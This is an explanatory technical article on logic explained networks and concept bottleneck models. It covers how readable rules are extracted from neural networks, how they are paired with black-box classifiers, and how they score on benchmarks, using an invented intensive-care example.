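# Logic Explained Networks: pairing a readable rule with a black-box model

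## What a logic explained network is and why it is paired with a black box

A logic explained network (LEN) is a neural network that classifies cases using properties a person can understand, and from which a person can extract a short logical rule for each class. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) proposed this family of networks for fields such as medicine and the courts, where someone has to be able to check the grounds for a decision. A LEN's rule can use only the properties its builders supplied. When those properties leave out something the task needs, the rule does worse than an ordinary neural network. Later researchers have responded by running a rule and an ordinary network side by side and merging their outputs, which was not part of the original design.

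A concept is a human-understandable yes/no property, such as "has a red beak", which the model scores between 0 and 1. Ciravegna and colleagues use "black box" for any classifier that cannot give human-understandable explanations of its decisions, usually a network that maps pixels directly to a class. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, define a concept bottleneck model as a function $g$ that maps the raw input $x$ to concept scores, followed by a function $f$ that maps those scores to the class. The prediction $f(g(x))$ therefore depends on the input only through the concepts. A radiologist can check whether the model scored "bone spur" as present, change that score, and see how the predicted arthritis grade changes.

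A logical rule joins conditions on concepts with "and", "or" and "not". The standard layout is disjunctive normal form (DNF), a list of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative is a list of conditions joined by "and".

Formally, a LEN is a function

$$f: [0,1]^k \to [0,1]^r$$

from $k$ concept scores to $r$ class scores. Plenty of ordinary networks fit that description. What sets a LEN apart is that every input has a name a person understands, and that training pushes each output to depend on only a few inputs. Anyone can then round all the scores to yes or no, tabulate which combinations of concepts produce which class, and write the table down as a short rule.

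### A running example

The following case and its numbers are invented. An intensive-care unit wants a model that flags patients at high risk. The model's three concepts are old, ventilated, and low blood pressure. A patient is actually at high risk if they are ventilated and either are old or have low blood pressure. A patient is also at high risk if their chest X-ray shows a certain sign, which none of the three concepts covers.

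The part of the pattern that the concepts can express is "ventilated and (old or low blood pressure)". In DNF, this is "(ventilated and old) or (ventilated and low blood pressure)". A patient might score 0.9 for old, 0.8 for ventilated and 0.3 for low blood pressure. Rounded at 0.5, these scores become yes, yes and no, so the first alternative holds and the rule flags the patient.

### The arrangements in the 2021 paper

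The simplest arrangement is a LEN working alone, which requires readable inputs. Ciravegna and colleagues tried this on MIMIC-II, a database of 32,536 intensive-care patients, to predict death or recovery 28 days after admission. They turned the records into 90 readable features, splitting blood pressure, for example, into five bands from very low to very high. One of the rules they extracted is that a patient dies if and only if the patient has had a stroke, is of high age and does not have atrial fibrillation. This rule is too crude for clinical use, but a doctor can read it and disagree with it, which isn't possible with a weight matrix.

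Pixels are not readable, so for images the LEN takes its inputs from a neural network that predicts readable concepts. The combination is a concept bottleneck model with a LEN as its second half. With photographs of birds, the first network predicted 108 attributes, such as bill shape and wing colour, and the LEN used them to identify one of 200 species. With handwritten digits, the first network recognised the digit and the LEN decided whether it was even; one extracted rule for "even" was "not one, not three, not five, not seven and not nine". The rule explains only the second step. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, make the general point that such an explanation is faithful to the explicit logical computation but does not show how the neural part arrived at its symbols. If the first network mistakes a seven for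 a four, the LEN will classify the digit as even, and the rule will correctly explain that step without revealing the mistake.

LENs can also form a cascade, in which the outputs of one serve as the input concepts of the next and each LEN has its own rules. In the paper's example, two LENs classify countries as electoral democracies or not. The first predicts 82 intermediate indices, such as freedom of expression, from 483 low-level indicators, such as media bias and party bans. The second uses those indices to classify the country.

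In the last arrangement a LEN runs in parallel with a black box and learns to imitate it. Both receive the same readable inputs. The black box makes the prediction, and the LEN trains on the black box's outputs instead of the true labels. For each class, training minimises the cross-entropy

$$L = -\sum_{n} \big[\, b_n \log p_n + (1-b_n)\log(1-p_n) \,\big]$$

where $n$ runs over the training cases, $b_n$ is the black box's score for the class and $p_n$ the LEN's. The sum is smallest when the two scores agree on every case. They did not agree that well in practice: on the intensive-care data the three types of LEN in the paper matched the black box on 77% to 80% of cases. Ciravegna and colleagues recommend this arrangement where accuracy matters most and an approximate explanation will do, and a LEN working alone where readability matters most and some loss of accuracy is acceptable.

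None of these arrangements combines the outputs of a rule and a black box into one prediction. When a LEN works alone or in a cascade, there is no black box. When it is placed on top of a concept predictor, the neural network supplies the concepts and the LEN alone determines the class. When it imitates a black box, the black box alone determines the class, and the LEN's output is used only for explanation. The phrase "paired with a black-box classifier" in the 2021 paper refers to imitation.

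### What the concepts leave out

The paper names the need for symbolic inputs as the main limitation of LENs, and mostly discusses the cost of annotating the concepts. A harder problem is that the annotated concepts may not contain the information needed to determine the answer.

Suppose every concept is a plain yes or no. Any rule must then give the same answer to all cases that share the same combination of concept values $c$. The best it can do is to pick the most common class $y$ for each combination, which gives an accuracy of

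$$A_{\text{concepts}} = \sum_c p(c)\,\max_y\, p(y \mid c).$$

A model with the whole input $x$ can pick the most common class for each input:

$$A_{\text{input}} = \sum_x p(x)\,\max_y\, p(y \mid x).$$

If the input determines the concept values, the second figure is at least as high as the first. It is higher whenever two cases share all their concept values but have different best answers. Neither more training data nor a longer rule closes that gap.

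In the invented unit, suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients satisfy "ventilated and (old or low blood pressure)". Of the other 700, 70 have the X-ray sign, spread evenly over the remaining combinations of concepts. Nine in ten patients in each of those combinations are at low risk, so the best rule classifies all 700 as low-risk. It is correct for 930 patients (93%) but misses 70 of the 370 high-risk patients, nearly a fifth. A black box that takes the X-ray as input could in principle identify all 70.

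Leaving a concept off the list reduces accuracy less when the listed concepts partly predict it. *Concept frustration* (2026) derives this for a simplified model in which everything is linear and normally distributed. In that model, the best accuracy attainable from the known concepts falls as they recover less of the missing signal. If the X-ray sign turned up almost only in patients who already satisfy the rule, leaving it out would barely reduce accuracy.

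Some tasks have a complete set of concepts. Koh and colleagues graded knee X-rays for arthritis using ten clinical variables that radiologists use to assign the grade. On a scale from 0 to 3, their best bottleneck models had a root-mean-square error of 0.418, against 0.441 for a standard network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. This is a favourable case because the concepts come close to defining the grade. Debot and Marra (2025) write in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* that it is often infeasible to design a concept set that captures everything the task needs, which makes a gap in accuracy inevitable.

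Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, deliberately created such a gap by keeping only nine of the 85 concepts in a set of animal photographs. On datasets reduced in this way, models limited to the remaining concepts lost accuracy, and the researchers' own model, which also uses unnamed variables, recovered it. Because the researchers chose how many concepts to remove, the size of the loss is a poor guide to what a real project should expect.

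The bird photographs are a harder case because researchers disagree on whether their concepts are complete. The data set, CUB, is the standard visual benchmark for concept models. Marcou and colleagues count its usual 112 attributes as complete because they predict the species perfectly. This perfect prediction results from how Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels. If most photographs of crows show black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings, even when its wings are out of view. Each species therefore has a unique, fixed list of attributes. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) instead used what annotators had marked in each photograph. The best classifier they could train on those marks named the right species 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept models report over 70%.

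The 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, because a single crowd worker annotated each photograph, with errors, and an image model may pick up shades of evidence that a yes/no mark loses. But the gap to 70% is large even with a generous allowance for noise, and Saralajew and colleagues class the benchmark as incomplete. Their reading seems more useful for anyone building a system, because a deployed model has to score what is in the picture it is given. A model that supposedly works only through concepts can reach 70% partly because of concept leakage, in which scores between 0 and 1 carry information about the class beyond the named concept.

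A concept set can also be complete for one class and not for another. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model that classifies pictures of clothing using concepts and extra, unnamed neurons. The paper reports that the extra neurons gave nearly constant output for trousers and dresses, which the concepts fully determine, but that their output varied a great deal for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which the concepts do not determine.

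### When to add a black box, and how

A rule can be less accurate than a black box even when no concept is missing. Debot and Marra give the example of a class that applies when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the class, but no linear formula over them can express it. A LEN's rule can express any yes/no pattern, but keeping it short can remove a concept that matters. In the invented unit, dropping low blood pressure shortens the rule to "ventilated and old", which misses patients whom a rule using all three concepts would have caught.

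Before adding anything, it therefore helps to know whether the problem lies in the concepts or the rule. One can test this by training a flexible classifier, which need not be readable, on the true concept values and comparing its performance with that of a black box trained on the raw input. If the two perform about equally well, the concepts suffice and the rule needs work, but if the classifier does much worse, the concepts are probably missing something. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses this idea to define a completeness score, which measures how well the concept scores can recover a model's predictions or, in a variant, the labels in a data set. Its flexible classifier is a small network with 500 hidden units.

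If a concept is missing and someone can name it, the cleanest remedy is to add it. A radiologist who can describe the X-ray sign can label it, which gives the model a fourth concept. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes using a black box as a teacher while training the step from concepts to class, which also keeps unreadable parts out of the finished model. This may well help when the concepts are sufficient but the model uses them badly. It cannot help when two patients have identical concept values and only one has the sign, because the finished model still has no information that distinguishes them.

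What remains is to let a black box contribute to the prediction itself. Such a model has a rule channel, which predicts from concepts through a rule or formula a person can read, and a black-box channel, which predicts from the raw input through features nobody has named. Papers also call the second a residual, a sidechannel or a sidepath. There are three main ways to combine the two:

- Add the outputs, so that the final score is the rule channel's score plus a correction from the black box, as in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022).
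- Send each case to one channel, so that a selector passes a patient either to the rule or to the black box and the chosen channel decides alone.
- Let a neural network pick or write the rule, so that the raw input determines which rule applies to a patient and the concepts determine what that rule concludes.

In 2020, Koh and colleagues had already suggested a direct connection from input to class for incomplete concept sets. They also noted that this connection prevents users from cleanly correcting a single concept, because it may carry information about the same concept. For example, a breathing tube is visible on a chest X-ray. If a nurse changes "ventilated" from yes to no, the rule channel responds, but a black-box channel that detects the tube may still push the patient's score towards high risk.

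## Building the rule channel

All three ways of combining the channels need a rule channel that classifies reasonably well on its own. Building one requires a set of concepts, a loss that matches the kind of rule wanted, and a way to make the network ignore most of the concepts, because a rule with a hundred conditions is unreadable.

### Turning the data into concepts

Tables of records need the least work. A yes/no field is already a concept, and dividing a number's range into bands turns it into several concepts, as with the blood-pressure bands in MIMIC-II. Sometimes one comparison with a reference is enough. Ciravegna and colleagues give the example of comparing gene activity with its level in a control group.

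A fixed cut point limits every rule built on it. If "old" starts at 65 but risk climbs at 75, no rule using "old" can express the pattern. Newer rule learners adjust the cut point during training. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) scores a number $x$ as $\sigma(\alpha(x-B))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets both the cut point $B$ and the sharpness $\alpha$. With $B=75$ and $\alpha=1$, a patient aged 77 scores 0.88 for "old" and a patient aged 73 scores 0.12.

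In *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) instead cover the range with overlapping labels such as low, medium and high, whose scores sum to one. Training shifts the overlaps but keeps the labels in order, so their names stay meaningful. For variables with more than 32 categories, such as diagnosis codes, their method learns groups of categories, giving conditions such as "the code is A, F or G".

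A rule channel for images needs annotated attributes and a network that predicts them. For the bird photographs, Ciravegna and colleagues started with 312 attributes, cleaned the labels species by species much as Koh and colleagues had done, and dropped any attribute found in fewer than ten species, which left 108.

The rule network can then train on the true concept values or on the predicted scores. If it trains on the true values, it is not exposed to the predictor's mistakes until it is in use. If it trains on the predicted scores, it can adapt to those mistakes but also exploit concept leakage.

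Rounding the scores loses information too. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, point out that the score pairs (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both become "no, yes", so no rule can tell the two cases apart. They suggest splitting the concept into finer ones if the difference matters.

### Matching the loss to the kind of rule

Let $y_n$ be 1 if case $n$ belongs to the class and 0 otherwise, and let $p_n$ be the network's score for that class. Suppose the rule must hold for every member of the class, and false alarms are tolerable. The loss is then

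$$L_{\text{class}\to\text{rule}} = \sum_n \max(0,\; y_n - p_n),$$

which penalises only class members with scores below 1. If instead every case that satisfies the rule must belong to the class, and misses are tolerable, the two terms swap places:

$$L_{\text{rule}\to\text{class}} = \sum_n \max(0,\; p_n - y_n).$$

The names in the 2021 paper are easy to confuse. Ciravegna and colleagues call the class-to-rule version an "IF rule" because they read it as "if the case is in the class, then the rule holds". Someone who wants a rule like "if ventilated and old, then high risk" needs the loss they label "Only IF".

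Each loss has a useless constant solution. A network that always outputs 1 has zero class-to-rule loss, and one that always outputs 0 has zero rule-to-class loss. Ciravegna and colleagues suggest fixing the network's bias terms or leaving them out to keep training from reaching these solutions.

In the invented intensive-care unit, the choice of loss matters because the X-ray concept is missing. The rule "ventilated and (old or low blood pressure)" satisfies the rule-to-class condition, since all 300 patients it flags are at high risk. No useful rule satisfies the class-to-rule condition. The 70 patients with the X-ray sign are spread over all the remaining combinations of concepts, so a rule that catches every high-risk patient has to flag all 1,000 patients.

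For an "if and only if" rule, which should hold for every member of the class and no other cases, the loss is the cross-entropy already given for imitation, with the true label $y_n$ in place of the black box's score $b_n$. The 2021 paper omits the formula's leading minus sign, and minimising the printed version would train the network to give wrong answers. All the supervised LEN experiments in that paper used the if-and-only-if loss. When one class is rare, a network can reach a low loss by neglecting it. Weighting each case inversely to the frequency of its class, as Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez do, helps prevent this.

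### Making the network use few concepts

With 108 concepts there are $2^{108}$ possible combinations, and a rule that mentions every concept can become a list of the training cases. The usual remedy starts with an L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda\sum|w|$ to the loss, where $w$ runs over the network's weights and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. This pushes weights that contribute little towards zero, and pruning then deletes the weakest connections. The three ready-made LENs in the 2021 paper differ mainly in what they prune.

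**The ψ network** prunes every neuron. All its neurons use the sigmoid, so every hidden value lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as a truth value. A strong L1 penalty applies to all layers. Halfway through training, the procedure keeps only the largest incoming weights at each neuron, a fixed number between 2 and 9, and then continues training with those weights. Each neuron now depends on so few inputs that a small formula can describe it, and substituting these formulas into one another gives a rule for the class. For example, if a class applies when exactly one of two concepts is present, one hidden neuron can learn "first and not second", another can learn "second and not first", and the output neuron can join them with "or".

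**The μ network** prunes only the input concepts. The L1 penalty applies to the weights between the concepts and the first hidden layer. Halfway through training, the procedure measures the length (the L2 norm) of the vector of weights leaving each concept, divides it by the largest such length, and drops every concept whose result is below 0.5. If the lengths for old, ventilated and low blood pressure were 1.6, 2.0 and 0.4, the normalised values would be 0.8, 1.0 and 0.2, and the procedure would drop low blood pressure. The rest of the network can be any size. All classes in one network would have to share the surviving concepts, so Ciravegna and colleagues trained a separate small μ network for each of 200 bird species.

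**The ReLU network** prunes nothing permanently. Its hidden neurons output $\max(0,z)$, where $z$ is the weighted sum of their inputs, so for any given case each neuron either outputs zero or passes $z$ on unchanged. Deleting the zero neurons leaves a chain of linear steps, which multiply out to a single one:

$$f(c)=\sigma(\hat W^{(c)}c+\hat b^{(c)}).$$

The weights need the superscript because they can change from case to case, as different cases can switch on different neurons. For the "exactly one of two" class, let the hidden neurons be $\max(0,c_1-c_2)$ and $\max(0,c_2-c_1)$, and let the output add them and subtract 0.5. The formula reduces to $c_1-c_2-0.5$ when only the first concept is present, and to $c_2-c_1-0.5$ when only the second is. The method ranks the concepts by these case-specific weights, keeps the important ones, and builds a small rule for that case. The network keeps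 its full capacity, but the rule for a whole class combines local rules that may share few concepts.

### The entropy layer

Barbiero and colleagues replaced pruning with a competition between concepts inside the first layer. Each class has its own copy of the layer. The relevance of concept $j$ is the sum of the absolute weights leaving it,

$$\gamma_j=\lVert W_j\rVert_1 .$$

A softmax turns these relevances into shares that sum to one, with a temperature $\tau$ that controls how sharply the largest stands out:

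$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{\gamma_j/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{\gamma_l/\tau}} .$$

The layer divides each share by the largest, multiplies the concept scores by the result, and then applies its weights as usual:

$$\tilde\alpha_j=\frac{\alpha_j}{\max_u\alpha_u},\qquad \tilde c_j=\tilde\alpha_j\,c_j,\qquad h=W\tilde c+b .$$

Training adds the entropy of the shares to the ordinary loss, summed over classes $i$:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\lambda\sum_i H(\alpha^i),\qquad H(\alpha)=-\sum_j\alpha_j\log\alpha_j .$$

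The entropy is zero when one concept has the entire share and highest when all concepts have equal shares, so lowering it makes the network rely on a few concepts. The extracted rule includes only concepts with $\tilde\alpha_j\ge 0.5$.

Suppose that in the invented unit the relevances are 1.9 for old, 2.1 for ventilated and 0.7 for low blood pressure, and that $\tau=0.7$.

| | Old | Ventilated | Low blood pressure |
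|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance $\gamma$ | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Share $\alpha$ | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Rescaled $\tilde\alpha$ | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Patient's score $c$ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| What the network receives, $\tilde c$ | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

The entropy is 0.89, against a maximum of $\log 3\approx 1.10$. Low blood pressure falls below 0.5 and drops out of the rule, but a small amount of it (0.04) still reaches the network, which is one way their outputs can differ. At $\tau=5$ the same relevances give rescaled values of 0.96, 1.00 and 0.76, so all three concepts stay. The formulas imply that a concept stays in the rule if its relevance is within $\tau\log 2\approx 0.69\,\tau$ of the largest. Temperature therefore directly controls rule length, and the paper used 0.7 for MIMIC-II and the birds and 5 for the other two data sets.

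Barbiero and colleagues compared the entropy penalty with an alternative, an L1 penalty on the relevances. Their toy dataset had eight rows, where one class was "exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$" and another was "$x_3$ or $x_4$". When the entropy layer was trained with the L1 penalty, the irrelevant $x_3$ kept a rescaled score of about 0.99 for the first class. With the entropy penalty, the scores of irrelevant features shrank to zero. Eight rows are weak evidence, but the result fits the mathematics, since L1 shrinks all the relevances while the entropy penalty favors differences between them.

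The settings affect the rule more than the network's accuracy. In a grid of twelve settings on the V-Dem democracy data, network accuracy stayed between 94.1% and 94.9%, while average rule length ranged from 1.6 to 3.3 terms and rule accuracy from 85.5% to 90.2%. It makes sense to tune on rule accuracy as well as network accuracy, as the researchers did in their main experiments.

Training follows the usual procedure. *PyTorch, Explain! A Python Library for Logic Explained Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) provides a ready-made entropy layer. Its sample program puts two standard layers on top of this layer, adds 0.00001 times the entropy penalty to the loss, and recovers the "exactly one of two" rule after about a thousand training steps.

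### The 2021 benchmarks

The two 2021 papers tested these networks on the same four tasks: survival in MIMIC-II, electoral democracy in V-Dem, even against odd handwritten digits in MNIST, and bird species in CUB. Both papers trained the networks on part of the data, extracted a rule for each class, and tested the networks and rules on held-out cases, repeating this over several splits. They compared the networks with two readable methods, decision trees and Bayesian rule lists, which find frequent combinations of conditions and use statistics to select an ordered list of them. Barbiero and colleagues added two black boxes, a plain neural network and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Both papers report identical figures for decision trees, so the table shows their results side by side. Each cell gives model accuracy (%), rule accuracy (%) and rule length in terms.

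| Method | MIMIC-II | V-Dem | MNIST even/odd | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.5 / 69.2 / 67 | 85.6 / 85.5 / 30 | 99.8 / 99.7 / 48 | 81.6 / 89.4 / 46 |
| Bayesian rule list | 76.4 / 70.6 / 58 | 91.2 / 91.2 / 146 | 99.8 / 99.8 / 1,352 | 90.8 / 96.0 / 8.9 |
| ψ network | 77.2 / 49.5 / 21 | 89.8 / 67.1 / 5.4 | 99.8 / 65.6 / 97 | 91.9 / 76.1 / 16 |
| μ network | 80.0 / 71.8 / 16 | 90.4 / 88.2 / 9.1 | 99.8 / 99.7 / 81 | 92.2 / 93.7 / 15 |
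| ReLU network | 80.1 / 70.3 / 40 | 92.1 / 90.2 / 18 | 99.9 / 99.7 / 73 | 92.3 / 88.0 / 61 |
| Entropy network | 79.1 / 66.9 / 3.5 | 94.5 / 89.9 / 3.1 | 99.8 / 99.6 / 50 | 93.0 / 95.2 / 3.7 |
| Plain neural network | 77.8 | 94.5 | 99.7 | 93.1 |
| Random forest | 78.9 | 93.1 | 99.96 | 91.9 |

The two accuracy figures in a cell, one for the model and one for its rule, are on different scales. A decision tree and its rule are the same thing, yet on the birds the tree scores 81.6% and its rule 89.4%. Barbiero and colleagues compute rule accuracy as the average F1 score over classes, which balances the share of flagged cases that are correct against the share of class members found. It is safer to compare two models or two rules than to subtract a rule's accuracy from a model's.

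On that reading, the μ and entropy networks did well, with rules about as accurate as those of trees and rule lists and usually much shorter. The entropy network's rule for recovery in MIMIC-II, for example, was "no liver disease, no stroke and no malignancy". The networks were also faster than Bayesian rule lists, which took more than a day on the bird data, compared with about three minutes for the entropy network.

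The set-up gave the networks some help, however. The researchers tuned the entropy network by grid search, but ran the Bayesian rule lists on default settings because tuning them was too slow, and capped the trees at five levels on the three two-class tasks to keep their rules short. The entropy network's very short rules also varied more between splits. On MIMIC-II, its consistency score, which counts how often the same concepts recur in the rules from different splits, was 29%, compared with 71% for the μ network. A hospital that retrains its model every few months may prefer rules with more stable concepts, even if they average 16 terms instead of 3.5.

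The near tie with the black boxes has little bearing on whether a rule channel needs a partner, because none of the four tasks gave the black box relevant information that the concepts lacked. On MIMIC-II and V-Dem, the plain neural network received the same readable features as the entropy network. On the digits and birds it received pixels, but the digit fully determines whether a number is even, and the cleaned attribute labels fully determine the species. The results show that training for short rules reduces accuracy only slightly when the concepts suffice.

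### Why the most readable network gives the worst rules

Ciravegna and colleagues rate the interpretability of ψ networks as very high because every neuron has a formula. But the networks' rules are the least accurate in every column of the table, and some make no sense. One alternative in a rule for "even" requires the digit to be both a six and a zero. A rule for MIMIC-II predicts death for any patient who has had a stroke, has a high severity score, or has a *normal* first reading of blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measure.

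On the digits, the ψ network is right 99.8% of the time, but its rule scores 65.6%. A network that accurate has learned the task, so most of the accuracy must be lost between the network and the rule. Ciravegna and colleagues blame the heavy penalty and pruning, which leave the network little capacity to learn, and the paper on the software library also blames extreme pruning, but that can't be the whole explanation.

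The likely cause is rounding at the hidden neurons. To give each neuron a formula, the extraction procedure treats its output as yes or no. Two hidden neurons might each output 0.4, which together is enough to push the final score past 0.5. Both round to "no", however, so the merged rule misses the case. Each additional layer adds more rounding, which fits the advice of Ciravegna and colleagues to use few hidden layers. The μ and entropy networks avoid the problem because extraction rounds only their inputs and final outputs. Formulas for hidden neurons are therefore of little use in a rule channel unless those neurons behave like logical operations.

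### Networks whose neurons are "and" and "or"

Another line of work makes the neurons behave that way by construction, so that the weights themselves spell out the rule. *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) gives a formula that needs only a special bias:

$$\hat y=\tanh\Big(\sum_i w_ix_i+\beta\Big),\qquad \beta=\delta\Big(\max_i|w_i|-\sum_i|w_i|\Big).$$

For example, a neuron might have three inputs with weights of 1, where $+1$ stands for true and $-1$ for false. With $\delta=1$ the bias is $-2$, so the sum is positive only if all three inputs are true, and the neuron computes "and". With $\delta=-1$ the bias is $+2$, so one true input is enough to make the sum positive, and the neuron computes "or". A layer of "and" neurons feeding a layer of "or" neurons is a rule in DNF. These layers allow two classes to be true at once, so a multi-class version adds a fixed final layer that approximates "exactly one".

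Perreault and colleagues use products instead of sums. Their "and" neuron computes

$$r=a\prod_j\big(1-A_j^{+}(1-c_j)\big)\big(1-A_j^{-}c_j\big),$$

where the weight $A_j$ lies between $-1$ and 1, $A_j^{+}$ is its positive part and $A_j^{-}$ the size of its negative part. A weight of 1 means that the rule requires the concept, $-1$ that it requires the concept's absence, and 0 that it ignores the concept. With $a=1$ and weights of 1 on old and ventilated only, the running example's patient scores $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. An "or" neuron then combines the rules for a class:

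$$p=1-(1-o)\prod_i(1-O_i r_i),$$

with weights $O_i$ between 0 and 1.

The numbers $a$ and $o$ account for information missing from the concepts. Here $a$ is the probability that the class applies when the rule's visible conditions hold, and $o$ is the probability that it applies when no rule fires. In the invented unit, $a$ would be 1 and $o$ would be 70/700, or 0.1. The rule channel then includes the rate at which it misses cases, but it still doesn't show which of the 700 patients have the X-ray sign.

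Such networks are hard to train because multiplying many factors below 1 nearly eliminates the signal that should adjust the weights. A hundred factors of 0.9, for example, multiply to about 0.00003. Perreault and colleagues start with 128 candidate rules and, after every pass through the data, replace those that have stopped learning with new random ones. After training, they round the weights one at a time to $-1$, 0 or 1, choosing whichever value gives the lowest loss, and prune every weight whose removal does no harm.

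They compared the result with the rule-based representation learner (RRL), which feeds similar "and" and "or" neurons into a weighted sum, and optimal decision diagrams, a generalisation of decision trees. XGBoost, a widely used ensemble of trees, was the black box. Each cell gives the F1 score (%) and the average number of rules.

| Data set | Neural logic network | RRL | Decision diagram | XGBoost |
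|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 / 8 | 100 / 314 | 83.9 / 30 | 99.9 |
| Chess endgame | 99.3 / 9 | 99.5 / 462 | 97.9 / 19 | 99.3 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1 / 7 | 98.9 / 35 | 97.7 / 3 | 99.0 |
| Monk's second problem | 79.2 / 19 | 95.3 / 101 | 66.7 / 17 | 87.9 |
| Adult income | 65.4 / 69 | 80.3 / 2,855 | 60.5 / 6 | 70.5 |

The neural logic network can find a short logical rule when one governs the data. For tic-tac-toe, it recovered exactly the eight winning lines. It fell well behind RRL on the income data, but that gap is somewhat suspect because RRL also beat XGBoost there by ten points. Another data set, on which way a balance scale tips, shows a limit of all such rules. The answer depends on comparing two products of weight and distance, which "and" and "or" can express only by listing all 625 cases.

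The kidney result also shows that rules with a perfect score on a dataset can be false in general. After merging the networks from five splits, Perreault and colleagues found four rules that classify all 400 patients correctly. One is "if the patient has diabetes, then the patient has chronic kidney disease", which holds for these 400 people but is medically false. The researchers warn against treating the rules as exact.

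Others have kept the pure "and/or" form and looked for better ways to find the rule. In *TT-Sparse*, Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) build networks from small learnable truth tables. Each table connects to only a few inputs, even during training, so the conversion to a rule is exact. They report better predictions with simpler rules than existing methods across 28 data sets.

Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, drop gradient training altogether. They fix the number of rules and let a solver search for the on/off weights that minimise

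$$\text{errors}+\alpha\sqrt{n/m}\times\text{conditions used},$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases, $m$ the number of inputs and $\alpha$ a price the builder sets. The price has a concrete meaning. With 1,000 patients and six inputs (three concepts and their negations), each extra condition must remove more than $12.9\,\alpha$ errors to earn its place. Their improved formulation also shrinks the search. For two rules in this example, the number of yes/no unknowns falls from 4,012 to 12. They report accuracy that matches or beats established rule and tree learners. The method needs a finished table of yes/no inputs, so with images the concept predictor has to come first, and the rule cannot help to train it.

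Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez asked which ingredient of these learners produces the accuracy, and their answer is awkward for anyone who wants a pure logical rule. They generated rules at random, trained only the weights attached to them, and found the result more accurate than every published gradient-trained rule learner they tested. Their own method, FLARE, accordingly lets rules vote. Each rule has at most three conditions and adds points to a class in proportion to how true it is:

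$$s_c(x)=b_c+\sum_r w_{rc}\,T_r(x),$$

where $T_r$ is the product of the scores of the rule's conditions and $w_{rc}$ the points it gives to class $c$. On 42 tabular data sets FLARE beat the other rule learners by 7.7 to 12.4 points of F1, matched random forests, and came within about a point of tuned boosted trees. It was also the most accurate rule-based second half for a concept bottleneck model in five of six settings, which included the bird photographs with the original per-photograph annotations.

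*Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) reports average accuracies on thirty tabular data sets of 77.9% for RRL and 79.2% for a medium-sized version of its own method, which uses about forty rules. A deeper version reached 83.2%, still well behind the black-box ensembles.

FLARE is accurate but harder to read than a short rule. In the paper's worked example, which predicts whether a 27-year-old woman with a master's degree earns more than $50,000, the living arrangement "not in family" adds 1.79 points towards the lower bracket, the degree subtracts 0.73, and being female adds 0.33. Anyone can inspect each of these and object to it, but the prediction depends on the sum of more than thirty rules. A doctor at a bedside can apply "ventilated and old" without a computer. If people need to apply the rule channel by hand like this, the builder should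 expect to lose some accuracy on data that no short rule governs. If they only need to audit its parts, weighted rules are the better choice.

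## Reading the rule out and checking it

A builder can't read a rule directly from the weights of a μ or entropy network, so they run the network on a set of cases, record its answers and summarise the results in logic. The rule describes the network's behaviour on those cases and can be wrong about its behaviour on others.

### From network to rule

Ciravegna and colleagues extract rules from all their LENs in essentially the same way. For one class, the steps are:

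1. Run the data through the trained network and record the class score for each case.
2. Round every concept score and every class score to 1 or 0, with the threshold at 0.5.
3. Build a truth table. Each row holds one case's rounded concepts and the network's rounded answer, which may differ from the true label.
4. Keep only the columns for concepts that survived pruning, and merge identical rows.
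5. Turn each row whose answer is 1 into an "and" clause, with "not" in front of every concept that is 0.
6. Join the clauses with "or".
7. Drop clauses that only a few cases support, since these may come from outliers, and simplify the rest.

A clause from step 5 also serves as the explanation for a single case. The entropy layer yields a separate truth table for each class, as Barbiero and colleagues describe. Their software library has one function that extracts a class's rule and another that scores the rule on unseen cases.

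Ciravegna and colleagues illustrate the procedure with XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A trained network outputs 1 for the score pairs (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3), which round to (0, 1) and (1, 0). The rounded pairs translate to "not first and second" and "first and not second", and joining these with "or" gives the correct rule for XOR.

In the invented intensive-care unit, suppose the network has learned the part of the pattern that the three concepts can express. Its truth table is then:

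| Old | Ventilated | Low blood pressure | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| any other combination | | | 0 |

Rows 111 and 110 differ only in blood pressure, so they reduce to "old and ventilated". Rows 111 and 011 differ only in age, so they reduce to "ventilated and low blood pressure". Joining the two with "or" gives "ventilated and (old or low blood pressure)".

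Suppose the data contain no patient of type 011, that is, nobody who is young, ventilated and has low blood pressure. The table loses its third row, and the procedure returns "old and ventilated", even though the network has not changed. If a patient of type 011 arrives later, the network may well flag them, but the rule will not, because the procedure treats every combination missing from the data as a "no". Step 7 can have the same effect when the data contain only two or three such patients.

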